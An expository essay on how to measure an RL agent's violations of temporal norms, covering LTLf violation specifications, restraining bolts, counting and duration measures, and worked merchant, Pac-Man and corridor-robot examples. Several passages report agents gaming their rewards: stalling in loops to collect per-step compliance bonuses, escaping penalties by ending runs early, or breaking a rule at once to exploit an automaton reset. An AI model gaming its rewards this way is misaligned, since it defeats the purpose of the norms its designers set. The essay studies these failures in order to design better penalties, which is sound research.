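# Measuring how badly a learning agent breaks a temporal norm

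## Temporal norms, violations and learning agents

A norm is a rule about how someone ought to behave, such as a traffic law, a clause in a contract or the custom of queuing. A temporal norm is one whose fulfilment depends on what happens over several moments, such as "return the book by Friday" or "keep quiet until the exam ends". Checking whether an agent has kept such a norm requires a trace, the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces in one run, because a snapshot of a single moment is not enough.

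Norms differ from physical limits in that an agent can break them and carry on. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2013) separates obligations from other constraints because a business process that breaches an obligation does not halt, and the firm can often make up for the breach by paying a penalty.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, is the study of such rules. It has become useful in practice through reinforcement learning, which trains software agents by giving them numerical rewards. Such an agent will pursue reward even when this breaks a norm, unless it is penalised for the violation, so its designer has to turn each violation into a number. Several ways of doing this look reasonable, but they differ in which behaviour they rank as worst, and an agent may learn different habits under each.

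### Three types of obligation

The usual classification has three types of obligation, and Governatori analyses an Australian consumer code for telephone companies that contains an example of each. When a customer complains by phone, the company must acknowledge the complaint immediately. This is a punctual obligation, which binds only at the moment of its trigger. Strictly speaking, it is the limiting case in which time plays no part. When the complaint comes by email, the company has two working days to acknowledge it. This is an achievement obligation, a duty to make something true at least once between a trigger and a deadline. While a complaint about a disputed sum remains unresolved, the company must not take credit management action over that sum. This is a maintenance obligation, a duty to keep something true from a trigger until a deadline. Any prohibition that lasts for a while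 is of this type, because what must stay true is that the prohibited action is not taken.

The types differ in when a violation can happen, which matters when counting violations. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with pandemic rules in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*. A person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until a negative test, and can violate this duty at every moment of that period. A person in quarantine must also report it before the negative test. This duty can be violated only once, at the deadline, if the person has not reported by then.

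Norms also differ in whether the obligation continues after the deadline. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) compares an invoice payable within 30 days with a wedding cake due before the party. A customer who hasn't paid after 30 days still owes the money, but a baker who misses the party no longer owes a cake, because the guests have no use for one. Counting the days late therefore makes sense for the invoice, but much less obviously for the cake.

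### Violation specifications

To attach a penalty to a violation, a designer first needs an exact statement of when one has occurred. Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, supplies the notation. It starts from atomic propositions, plain statements such as "the corridor is occupied" that are true or false at each step. It combines them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and adds a few operators for time. At any given step of a trace:

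- ○φ ("next") is true if there is a next step and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from now up to, but not including, that one.
- ◇φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- □φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later step.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no formula means "p is obligatory". Suppose a formula X were true on exactly the traces that comply with the obligation. Its negation would have to mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it, and ¬X would have to be true on every trace. Any trace that complies with the obligation would then make both X and ¬X true, a contradiction.

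A violation specification is a formula that picks out the traces in which the agent breaks the norm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan give one for each type of obligation in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning). In their notation, β is the trigger, α is what the norm requires and δ is the deadline.

| Type | Violation specification | In words |
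|---|---|---|
| Punctual | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | At some step the trigger occurs and α is false |
| Maintenance | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | After some trigger, α fails before the deadline has passed |
| Achievement | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After some trigger, the deadline arrives with α still undone |

In the emailed complaint example, each step is one day. The complaint arrives on Monday, which makes β true, and δ becomes true on Thursday, after two working days have passed. If the company acknowledges the complaint on Tuesday, ¬α is false that day, so ¬α U δ is false on Monday and there is no violation. If the company does nothing through Wednesday, ¬α U δ is true on Monday and the specification is true of the trace.

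Under these formulas, an acknowledgement on Thursday comes too late because δ is already true by then, whereas Soldà and colleagues treat the deadline step as the last chance to comply. This difference hardly matters when each step is one second, but it might when each step is one day. If the trace stops on Wednesday, δ never becomes true, so the trace contains no violation even if the company did nothing. An agent that can end its own run early could therefore escape a penalty.

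### How a learning agent meets a norm

Researchers model a reinforcement learning agent's environment as a labelled Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function Pr(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function R, and a labelling function L that gives the atomic propositions true in each state. Some versions label pairs of states and actions, so that a norm can cover the agent's actions as well as its states. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of its position, its speed and whether anyone is nearby. The actions might be to accelerate, hold speed or brake, and the labels might be "people" and "slow".

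The labels connect the numbers a learning agent works with to logical formulas. Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that the labels need not exist in advance, because software can compute them from the agent's observations as it enters a state.

By trial and error the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The return from step t is

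G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

where R_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that falls ten steps ahead counts for about 3.5 now.

A penalty is just a negative reward. Neufeld and colleagues pair each violation specification φᵢ with a positive number rᵢ, in a device they call a normative restraining bolt, and the learner receives

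R′ = R − Σ rᵢ

where the sum runs over the norms that the agent breaks at that step. Rewarding compliance may look like the same thing with the sign changed, but it has a different effect. A company complies with a rule about complaints on every day when nobody complains. A reward for compliance would therefore pay an agent for letting time pass, and the agent might prolong its run to collect more. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, cite this problem as the reason for punishing violations instead.

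The reward in a Markov decision process depends only on the present state and action, whereas a temporal norm also depends on the past. For example, an agent that knows only that it is Thursday and the inbox is open cannot tell whether an acknowledgement went out on Tuesday. A finite automaton can track the relevant history. It has a fixed set of internal states and moves between them according to the labels it reads at each step. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, which is in a final state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the formula.

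Three automaton states are enough for the emailed complaint: nothing owed, acknowledgement owed, and deadline missed. The learner treats the automaton's state and the environment's state together as its own state, so it can learn to hurry only when an acknowledgement is due. If the environment has |S| states and the automata for N norms have n₁, …, n_N states, there can be up to |S| · n₁ · … · n_N combined states.

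Both restraining-bolt papers reset the automaton after each violation. Without the reset, it would stay in its final state for the rest of the run, because once a trace satisfies a formula that begins with ◇, every continuation satisfies it too. The learner could not then tell a new violation from an old one. For a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it occupied just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force and the agent can break it again at the next step.

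### Why a yes-or-no verdict is not enough

A violation specification determines only whether the agent broke the norm in a given trace. That might be enough if a fully compliant trace were always available and the agent could be sure of producing it, but often neither condition holds.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni describe a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore in a forest and carries them to a market, under a norm against entering areas where bandits attack. The only way out of the home area leads through one of these areas, so under the formula for full compliance the merchant cannot leave. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan trained an agent in a version of the same game. With only the norm against danger in force, the agent circled near its home until the episode ended. After they added a duty to reach the market before sunset, every possible trace broke one norm or the other. With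 the market duty ranked higher, the agent crossed the first dangerous area and avoided a second one, although the path through it offered more resources.

The merchant could not have learned that detour from a single verdict per trace. Once it has crossed the first area, it has broken the norm against danger whatever it does next, so the verdict would give it no reason to stay out of the second area.

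Ranking the norms alone doesn't help much either. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Every drive carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, a strict ranking keeps the car parked permanently. Anyone who wants the car to drive accepts some risk in exchange for transport, and the learner needs both measured on the same scale.

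A measure of violation therefore ranks traces from better to worse and sets how much a violation counts against task reward. Multiplying every penalty by ten while leaving the task reward unchanged preserves the ranking, but each violation then counts ten times as much against the reward, so the agent may behave quite differently.

The same researchers' experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man show this trade-off. They trained agents under a norm against eating ghosts, each of which is worth 200 points, and searched for a suitable penalty between 50 and 5,000. At the low end of that range, an agent still gains by eating a ghost. As the penalty rose, violations and scores fell until both levelled off. With no norm, agents trained with a common algorithm, deep Q-networks, ate an average of 3.7 ghosts a game and scored 1,490 points. With the penalty selected by the search, agents trained with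 the same algorithm ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games and scored 869. They therefore scored about 620 points less per game, or 168 less for each ghost not eaten. This comparison is rough because the two groups also trained for different lengths of time.

### Three traces in a corridor

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a delivery robot must stay at or below 1 m/s while people are in a corridor. Time runs in one-second steps, people are present throughout, and the robot keeps to the limit except where the table shows otherwise.

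| Trace | Speed when over the limit | Steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 m/s | Six consecutive steps |
| B | 2.0 m/s | One step |
| C | 1.3 m/s | Three separate single steps |

The norm is a maintenance obligation. Its trigger is the presence of people, its deadline is the moment the corridor empties, and the condition to maintain is the label "slow", which is true at 1 m/s or less. All three traces satisfy the violation specification, so they get the same verdict. Part of the problem is that "slow" is false at both 1.2 m/s and 2.0 m/s, so the size of the breach is lost before the logic is applied.

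People may disagree about which trace is worst. A pedestrian afraid of being hit would probably choose B, where the robot reaches twice the limit. A building manager concerned with how long people shared the corridor with a speeding robot would choose A. Trace C is neither the fastest nor the longest, but the robot twice returns to within the limit and then breaks it again. Someone judging a human driver might consider that worse than anything in A or B.

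## Counting violations

The simplest way to measure violations is to count them, but there are at least three ways to do so. A designer can count flagged steps, which are the time steps at which the agent breaks at least one norm. A designer can also count the norms the agent breaks at each step, and may then add up these counts over the whole trace. The third option is the onset count, which is the number of separate, continuous episodes of violation. The three corridor traces score as follows.

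| Trace | Flagged steps | Norms broken, added over all steps | Onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Trace A is worst by number of flagged steps, and trace C is worst by number of onsets. None of the counts reflects that the robot in trace B reached twice the limit.

With a single norm in force, the number of flagged steps equals the total of norms broken. With several norms the two can differ, even if the extra norms demand nothing new. Suppose the building manager replaces the speed rule with two rules, one for when staff are in the corridor and one for when visitors are. If both groups are present throughout, each of the six speeding steps in trace A now breaks two norms. The total rises from 6 to 12, although the robot drives exactly as before and the six flagged steps still form one unbroken episode. The total of norms broken therefore depends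 partly on how the drafters divided up their rules. A designer who notices the overlap can compensate by halving the penalty for each rule.

### The Travelling Merchant and violation counting

The Travelling Merchant game takes place on a grid with the merchant's home on one side, the market on the other, and trees, rocks and dangerous areas in between. The merchant earns points for collecting wood and ore and for each item it unloads at the market. When bandits attack, it can fight them, hand over its goods, or try to escape. Escape attempts often fail, and the attack then continues. Labels record the type of square the merchant is on, what lies next to it, whether it is under attack and what it is carrying.

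*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) uses a version in which every move must bring the merchant closer to the market, so it cannot stay at home. One norm forbids it to be in a dangerous area, and another requires it to negotiate when attacked, which it does by handing over its goods. Neufeld first trained the merchant with the method from an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which imposes the same penalty at each step whether the agent breaks one norm or several. The merchant fought the bandits. It was already breaking the norm against danger, so fighting let it keep its goods without adding to the penalty.

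To tell such cases apart, Neufeld defined the set of violations for a state s and an action a:

viol(s, a) = {¬l : the norms make l obligatory, and l does not follow from the facts}

Here l is a literal, meaning an atomic proposition or its negation. The facts are the labels of s, the action a, and whatever follows from them under rules such as "handing over goods counts as negotiating". A theorem prover determines which obligations and facts hold. The definition covers omissions as well as forbidden acts. If the merchant ought to negotiate and nothing it does counts as negotiating, the set contains a violation, even without a rule that fighting is not negotiating.

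The members of this set are literals, so splitting a norm does not always enlarge the set. The separate speed rules for staff and visitors both require "slow", so a speeding robot adds only ¬slow. The set would grow if the manager instead added a rule against alarming people and declared that speeding counts as alarming them.

Neufeld then calls a step compliant if its set of violations is empty, and defines the expected non-compliance count of a policy π:

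compl(s, a) = 1 if viol(s, a) is empty, and 0 otherwise

ENCC(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ (1 − compl(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The sum runs over all steps t, and E is the average over the traces that the policy may produce. Each non-compliant step adds γᵗ, whether the agent breaks one norm there or ten, so the result is a discounted count of flagged steps. Alcaraz describes the value that the agent learns as minus the expected number of violations, so that −2 would mean two violations. This is exact only without discounting and with at most one violation per step. The count also differs from an onset count. If the merchant tries to escape three times and fails each time, the count includes three flagged steps from one episode.

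In each state, the agent chooses an action in three steps:

1. It keeps the actions with the lowest expected discounted number of flagged steps from now on.
2. Among those, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms now, that is, those with the smallest viol(s, a).
3. Among those, it keeps the actions with the highest expected task reward, and picks one at random if several remain.

This is a lexicographic order, in which a lower-priority objective counts only when options tie on every higher-priority one. In the dangerous area, fighting and handing over the goods lead to the same number of flagged steps, but fighting breaks two norms and handing over the goods breaks one, so the retrained merchant handed over the goods.

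Neufeld puts the long-run count first because an agent that minimizes only present violations can end up in a position where every option is a violation. In one of Neufeld's examples, a self-driving car obeys every rule as it drives down a one-way street, but the street leads only to a private road. The car must then either enter the private road or reverse illegally. A car that had counted future violations would have taken another route.

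This foresight was tested on a changed map. The original map has two dangerous areas, and the merchant can avoid the second. The new map has four. After the unavoidable first area, the merchant can either enter a second and meet no more bandits, or go round it and then have to pass through two others. The trained agent entered the second area, breaking the norm once to avoid breaking it twice later. This is one demonstration on one small map, and the choice also depends on distance. With γ = 0.9, two violations on consecutive steps count for less than one violation now if they begin at least seven steps ahead.

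### What the choice rule ignores

The rule ranks routes by their flagged steps and considers the number of norms broken only to settle ties. Suppose one route breaks five norms in a single step, while another breaks one norm in that step and one in the next. With γ = 0.9, their expected non-compliance counts are 1 and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The agent therefore takes the first route, and would do so even if it broke fifty norms. Few people would agree with this ranking if each norm protected a different person.

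Even when routes tie on flagged steps, the agent compares only the norms it would break now. For example, two routes might be non-compliant at the same two steps. The first breaks one norm now and five at the next step, while the second breaks two now and one at the next. The agent takes the first route because it breaks fewer norms now, and so breaks six norms in total instead of three.

Summing a penalty of |viol(s, a)|, the number of norms broken, over every step would reverse both choices. Neufeld considers penalties that grow with the extent of the violation, but objects that a designer would again have to find the right scale for them. This objection is strong when penalties and task reward are added together. In a lexicographic order, however, task reward is never traded off against the norms, so the designer only needs a scale for comparing norms with one another. The rule already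 uses such a scale to break ties, counting every violation equally.

The rule relies on exact ties, which is a problem in practice. Actions that lead to no violations tie at zero, but in an unpredictable environment the agent can only estimate the other values, and two estimates will rarely be identical. The number of norms broken might therefore seldom affect the choice.

Neufeld's method is also limited to norms without deadlines. The set of violations depends only on the present labels and action, so the method can compute every count before training. On the merchant game, computing the counts took 484 milliseconds and then cut training time by more than 99 per cent, because the theorem prover no longer had to run at each step. But a table of present labels and actions doesn't include earlier events, and Neufeld leaves temporal obligations to future work.

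### Restraining bolts and their resets

Automata provide the missing memory. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues attached rewards to temporal formulas, so that a learner earns extra reward when its trace satisfies one. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan used normative restraining bolts, which penalize violations instead.

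The agent is penalized each time an automaton enters its final state, so the number of penalties depends on the reset. In the following example, a delivery robot has two obligations. Its maintenance obligation is to keep to the speed limit from when people enter the corridor until the corridor empties. Its achievement obligation is to hand over a parcel between the arrival of an order and the ringing of a bell, but it never does so.

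| Step | Event | Speed duty after the step | Parcel duty after the step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor empty, no order | Not in force | Nothing owed | None |
| 2 | People enter, order arrives, robot slow | In force | Parcel owed | None |
| 3 | Robot slow | In force | Parcel owed | None |
| 4 | Robot speeds | In force | Parcel owed | Speed |
| 5 | Robot speeds | In force | Parcel owed | Speed |
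| 6 | Robot speeds | In force | Parcel owed | Speed |
| 7 | Robot slow, bell rings | In force | Nothing owed | Parcel |
| 8 | Robot speeds | In force | Nothing owed | Speed |
| 9 | Robot slow | In force | Nothing owed | None |
| 10 | Corridor empties, robot slow | Not in force | Nothing owed | None |

Each time the robot speeds, the speed automaton enters its final state and then returns to "in force", so the robot incurs another penalty if it is still speeding one step later. It incurs four in all. When the bell rings, the parcel automaton enters its final state and then returns to "nothing owed". The robot incurs one penalty for the parcel and no more at steps 8 to 10, although the parcel is still on board.

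For a maintenance obligation, a restraining bolt usually counts the steps at which the agent breaks the norm. It would penalize the robot six times in trace A, once in trace B and three times in trace C.

Going back to the previous state works well in the middle of the period but has odd effects at its ends. These effects follow from the transition function in Neufeld and colleagues' 2025 paper, which builds the resets into the decision process. One example is the rule that a telephone company must not take credit management action while a complaint remains unresolved, where the trigger is the arrival of the complaint and is true on one day only. If the company takes action that same day, the automaton goes straight from its initial state to its final state. The reset sends it back to the initial state, where no duty is in force, so the company can continue for four more days without adding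 to the count. If it had waited a day and then taken action for those four days, it would have incurred four violations, so it incurs fewer by breaking the rule immediately.

The opposite happens at the deadline, because the violation specification for a maintenance obligation still counts a breach on that step and the reset then leaves the obligation in force. A robot that is speeding when the corridor empties would keep accumulating violations until it slowed down, even with nobody left in the corridor. A designer can avoid both problems if a label stays true for the whole period, such as "a complaint is unresolved" or "people are present". The rule can then be written as a punctual obligation, which applies anew at every step, with the specification ◇(β ∧ ¬α).

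The difference between the two kinds of duty also makes raw counts hard to compare. In their Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld and colleagues combined the norm against eating ghosts with an achievement obligation to eat one before the score reaches 100. An agent can eat up to four ghosts per game, but it can break the achievement obligation only once, because the trigger occurs only at the start. Deep Q-network agents trained without norms ate 3.7 ghosts per game and broke the achievement obligation 0.65 times per game. The first count is nearly six times the second, but as shares of the possible maximum they are 93 and 65 per cent. The researchers therefore divided each norm's count by its maximum when they scored policies. For a maintenance obligation, that maximum grows with the length of the run.

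### An automaton that counts onsets

An automaton that counts onsets instead must record whether the agent was already breaking the norm one step earlier. For the speed rule, three states are enough: the duty is not in force, the robot is keeping it, or the robot is breaking it. The robot receives a penalty only when the automaton enters the "breaking" state from another state. While the robot keeps speeding, the automaton stays in that state and adds no penalty. In the ten-step example, the robot would receive penalties at steps 4 and 8, and traces A, B and C would have one, one and three penalties.

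*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) is a precedent for attaching numbers to the moves between states. It defines a reward function on pairs of norm states, one before and one after each step, so a penalty can depend on the previous norm state as well as the current one.

Restraining bolts can produce the same count with a different formula. Let v stand for "people are present and the robot is not slow". The specification

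◇(¬v ∧ ○v)

is true when a step without a violation comes immediately before a step with one. If the automaton returns to its initial state after each penalty, it cannot charge again until it has read another step without a violation. The formula misses a violation that begins on the very first step of the run, because no earlier step exists. The designer can correct this by starting the automaton as though it had just read a compliant step.

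### The discounted-count theorem

Since the penalties depend on visits to final states, it is possible to say exactly what a fully norm-abiding learner minimizes. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues treat each norm as a separate objective. Let Rᵢ be 1 at every step where the automaton for norm i enters a final state, and 0 at every other step. A policy is maximally compliant if, from every starting state, it achieves the highest possible expected return on −Rᵢ for every norm i at once. Their theorem states that such a policy minimizes the expected discounted count of violations of each norm:

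E[ Σ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The proof is a change of sign, because maximizing the negative of a sum is the same as minimizing the sum. The theorem nearly restates the definition, but it does show that the learner minimizes the visits that the automata register. Any fault in a reset therefore carries over into the count.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent will learn such a policy when it has a task to do, which depends on the size of the penalties. A maximally compliant policy may not exist. The paper proves that one does if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms at once. This condition fails for the merchant that has to cross a dangerous area to reach the market before sunset, so in that case the designer has to rank or weigh the norms.

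Counting violations separately for each norm can also reverse the choice made by Neufeld's rule. In the earlier example, one route breaks five norms in one step and the other breaks one norm in each of two steps. If every penalty is r, task reward is the same on both routes and γ = 0.9, restraining bolts give a total discounted penalty of 5r for the first route and 1.9r for the second. The agent now chooses the second route, even though it has more flagged steps. This is an improvement, but it also makes the penalty depend more on how norms are split. Separate speed rules for staff and visitors have separate automata, so a speeding robot is penalized twice even though both rules require the same thing.

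All these counts treat a violation with a good excuse like any other, unless the designer has written an exception for it. In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) extends restraining bolts so that the agent may also break a norm when the values behind the norm justify doing so.

### Why counting compliant steps fails

A bonus for every compliant step, as opposed to a penalty for every violation, pays the agent for letting time pass.

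Neufeld and colleagues show in their 2024 paper how this can defeat the purpose of the norm. Their example is a small merchant map with one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. A norm forbids it to take wood from the tree, and it receives a bonus r at every step where it complies. Starting in the dangerous area, it has three policies to consider:

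- **Obey.** It takes only the ore and goes to the market. The expected return is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- **Take the wood.** It takes both resources to the market and loses one bonus. The expected return is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- **Stall.** It stays among the bandits and keeps trying to escape, which always fails in this version. After 15 attempts the damage ends the run and costs it 50 points. The expected return is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

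Obeying beats taking the wood only if the lost bonus is worth more than the extra points. Comparing the two returns gives

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

Stalling pays the bonus for fifteen steps instead of ten. Obeying beats it only if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

With γ = 0.9, the bonus must be above 103.14 and below 59.99, which is impossible. The returns for three bonus sizes show what happens instead.

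| Bonus per compliant step | Obey | Take the wood | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 434 | 465 | 426 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | 863 |

The merchant does best by taking the wood when the bonus is below about 73.6, and by stalling when it is higher. Once the bonus reaches 110, obeying is better than taking the wood, but stalling is still better than either. The researchers saw the same tendency in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles that prolonged the run.

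Changing the discount factor can make the bonus work. With γ = 0.8, any bonus between about 76.2 and 123.2 would make obeying the norm the best of the three policies. But the researchers note that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor to suit the task.

Counting violations removes the conflict without changing γ. Suppose the merchant receives no bonus and is penalized p points for taking wood. With γ = 0.9, obeying is worth 75.4 points, taking the wood is worth 143.0 − 0.656p, and stalling is worth −10.3. The merchant obeys whenever p is above 103.14, the same lower limit as before. There is no upper limit, because a merchant that leaves the tree alone never incurs the penalty.

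## Measuring how long a violation lasts

In the corridor example, each step lasted one second, so counting flagged steps also counted seconds. A designer can also measure the time directly. For a maintenance obligation, the violation duration is the total time during which the obligation is in force and the agent fails to meet it. For an achievement obligation, the corresponding measure is lateness, the time from the deadline until the agent fulfills the obligation. If the agent never fulfills it, lateness grows until the run ends.

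Let V(t) be 1 if the agent is breaking a maintenance obligation at time t, and 0 if it is not. Over a run of length T, the violation duration is

D = ∫₀ᵀ V(t) dt

In a simulation with steps of length Δt, the duration of a violation is Δt times the number of violating steps. The duration is 6 seconds for trace A, 1 second for trace B and 3 seconds for trace C. The pauses between the three episodes in trace C do not affect the duration, and neither does the robot's speed in trace B.

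### The length of a time step

Now suppose an engineer halves the time step so that the robot can react faster. The robot drives exactly as before.

| Trace | Violating steps of 1 s | Violating steps of 0.5 s | Duration | Onsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 6 s | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 s | 1 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 s | 3 |

If the robot loses 1 point per violating step, shortening the steps from one second to half a second raises the penalty for trace A from 6 to 12. Suppose speeding for those six seconds earns the robot a 9-point bonus for a quick delivery. It then gains 3 points by speeding with one-second steps but loses 3 with half-second steps, although nobody meant to change the rule.

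The fixed penalty in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* is of this kind. One of the paper's two training methods ranks compliance strictly above task reward, so doubling every penalty does not change the agent's choices. The other adds the penalty to the task reward, so the step length can affect those choices.

The remedy is to set a penalty rate of c per second and apply a penalty of c·Δt at each violating step. The discount factor also has to be adjusted for step length, because it applies once per step. If γ is 0.9 for a one-second step, it should be √0.9, or about 0.949, for a half-second step. At 1 point per second, the discounted penalty for trace A, counted from the moment the robot starts to speed, is then 4.69 with one-second steps and 4.57 with half-second steps. Without either correction, the half-second steps would give 7.18.

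Measured duration can still change a little with the step length. If readings are one second apart, a robot that exceeds the limit for 0.4 seconds may go unnoticed or may count as speeding for a full second. Unlike the doubling, this error shrinks as the steps get shorter.

### The duration calculus

*A Calculus of Durations* (Zhou, Hoare and Ravn, 1991) introduced a logic for reasoning about accumulated time. *Duration Calculus* (Hansen and Zhou, 1997) describes its foundations. A state P is a function of time that equals 1 when some condition holds and 0 otherwise. The duration of P between times b and e is the integral of P(t) from b to e. Hansen and Zhou assume that a state changes only finitely often in any finite interval, which guarantees the integral exists.

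Their running example is a gas burner. Gas leaks whenever it flows without a flame, so Leak(t) is 1 when Gas(t) is 1 and Flame(t) is 0. Some leakage is unavoidable, because gas must flow briefly before it ignites, and the burner needs a moment to detect that a flame has gone out. The requirement is therefore that gas may leak for at most one twentieth of any interval that lasts a minute or more:

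if e − b ≥ 60 s, then 20 ∫ᵇᵉ Leak(t) dt ≤ e − b

where the integral runs from b to e. The one-minute minimum is necessary because an interval that begins with a leak and ends a moment later consists entirely of leakage.

Counting leaks cannot replace this requirement. Twenty leaks of 0.1 seconds within one minute total 2 seconds, which is within the 3-second limit, but a single 4-second leak exceeds it.

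Hansen and Zhou give two design rules that are easier to build into a burner and together imply the requirement. No leak may last longer than one second, and at least thirty seconds must pass between leaks. An interval that contains n full one-second leaks lasts at least 31n − 30 seconds, since there are n − 1 gaps. For three leaks that is 63 seconds, in which the requirement allows 3.15 seconds of leakage, and the margin grows with each further leak. One or two leaks total at most 2 seconds, which is less than the 3 seconds allowed in the shortest interval the requirement covers.

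The requirement applies to every interval, whereas a penalty on total duration applies only to the whole run. Over an hour, 180 one-second leaks and one three-minute leak have the same total duration, but the long leak is far more dangerous. To teach a learner the difference, a designer has to penalize leakage within a moving window and therefore include recent leaks in the learner's state.

Even the windowed version is a proxy for the actual danger, a build-up of unburned gas. In *Hybrid Systems in TLA+* (1993), Lamport wrote a requirement that limits the gas concentration directly, and proved that the rules about leak times imply it if the gas disperses quickly enough. Duration is a good measure of harm only where a connection like this holds.

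Duration is also a poor measure of violations that take no time. If the gas comes on at one instant and the flame lights immediately after, there is a leak, but its duration is zero. The same would be true of a car that crosses a solid line, if the violation is the crossing itself.

### Deleting steps from a trace

Another approach asks how much of a trace would have to disappear for the rest to comply. Tumova and colleagues used it in *Least-violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules* (2013) to plan routes for robots that cannot obey every rule. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended it to continuous driving. They define a trace's "level of unsafety" under a rule as

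λ = min Σ dᵢ · w

where the sum runs over the deleted steps, dᵢ is the duration of step i, and w is a weight for the rule. The minimum is over all sets of steps whose deletion leaves a compliant trace. The weight on a move between states could also stand for something other than time. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey, gives distance as the usual alternative, which would charge a car for metres travelled in the wrong lane.

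In the following trace, each step lasts one second, people are in the corridor throughout, and both rules have a weight of 1. The robot has the same speed and parcel duties as in the earlier ten-step example.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Order arrives, robot slow |
| 2 | Robot speeds |
| 3 | Robot speeds |
| 4 | Bell rings, robot slow |
| 5 | Robot slow |
| 6 | Robot slow, hands over parcel |

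For the speed rule, the smallest deletion that makes the trace comply is steps 2 and 3. This removes 2 seconds, which equals the duration of the violation. For the parcel rule, deleting step 4 is enough, because without the bell there is no deadline. This removes only 1 second, although the parcel was 2 seconds late, and it would still remove 1 second if the robot had handed the parcel over at step 60. The amount of time deleted therefore does not measure lateness.

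A similar problem can arise with a maintenance obligation. In the earlier case, the telephone company waits a day and then takes credit management action for four days. Deleting the day of the complaint removes the obligation, so the four-day violation counts as one day. The two measures agree when the obligation arises again at every step, as it does under the speed rule while people are present.

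The driving rules that Reyes Castro and colleagues tested avoid this difficulty because each concerns a single position or a single move. In one simulation, a car had to pass two obstacles in its lane. Under rules against driving on the pavement or in the wrong direction, the car returned to its own lane between the obstacles and then pulled out again. It therefore spent little time driving in the wrong direction, and its level of unsafety was 46.4, but it changed lanes more often.

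Measuring duration alone had favoured weaving between lanes. The researchers then added a penalty of 10 for each crossing of the dotted centre line, however long the crossing took. With this penalty, the car stayed in the wrong lane until it had passed both obstacles. This route had a level of unsafety of 84.1, compared with 87.4 for the weaving route under the same rules.

### Suspending a norm

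Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, adapt the idea to environments with chance events and to runs that never end. At every step the agent chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, the norm's automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had not happened. The agent then pays

Viol = Σ γᵗ w

where the sum runs over the steps t at which it suspends the norm. It can also revise its account of the past. After each new event, it works out again which earlier steps it should treat as suspended to keep the total cost low.

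In one example, a vacuum-cleaning robot has a discount factor of 0.99, a duty to keep the rooms clean with a weight of 1, and a norm against damage to itself with a weight of 200. The robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. If it waits, it suspends the cleaning duty three times, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701. If it vacuums immediately, the penalty is 200. The robot therefore waits, and cleans up any mess in the other room in the meantime.

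A second scenario has a less comfortable result. There is broken glass on the floor, and the robot can warn the only person in the building about it, at the risk of interrupting a phone call. It gives the warning and then leaves the glass there forever. The expected cost of the interruption is 3.96, and the cost of suspending the cleaning duty at every future step is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

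The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 points for damage. Without discounting, the total for the permanent mess would exceed the points for damage after about 200 steps. With discounting, the total for a violation that never ends is at most w/(1 − γ).

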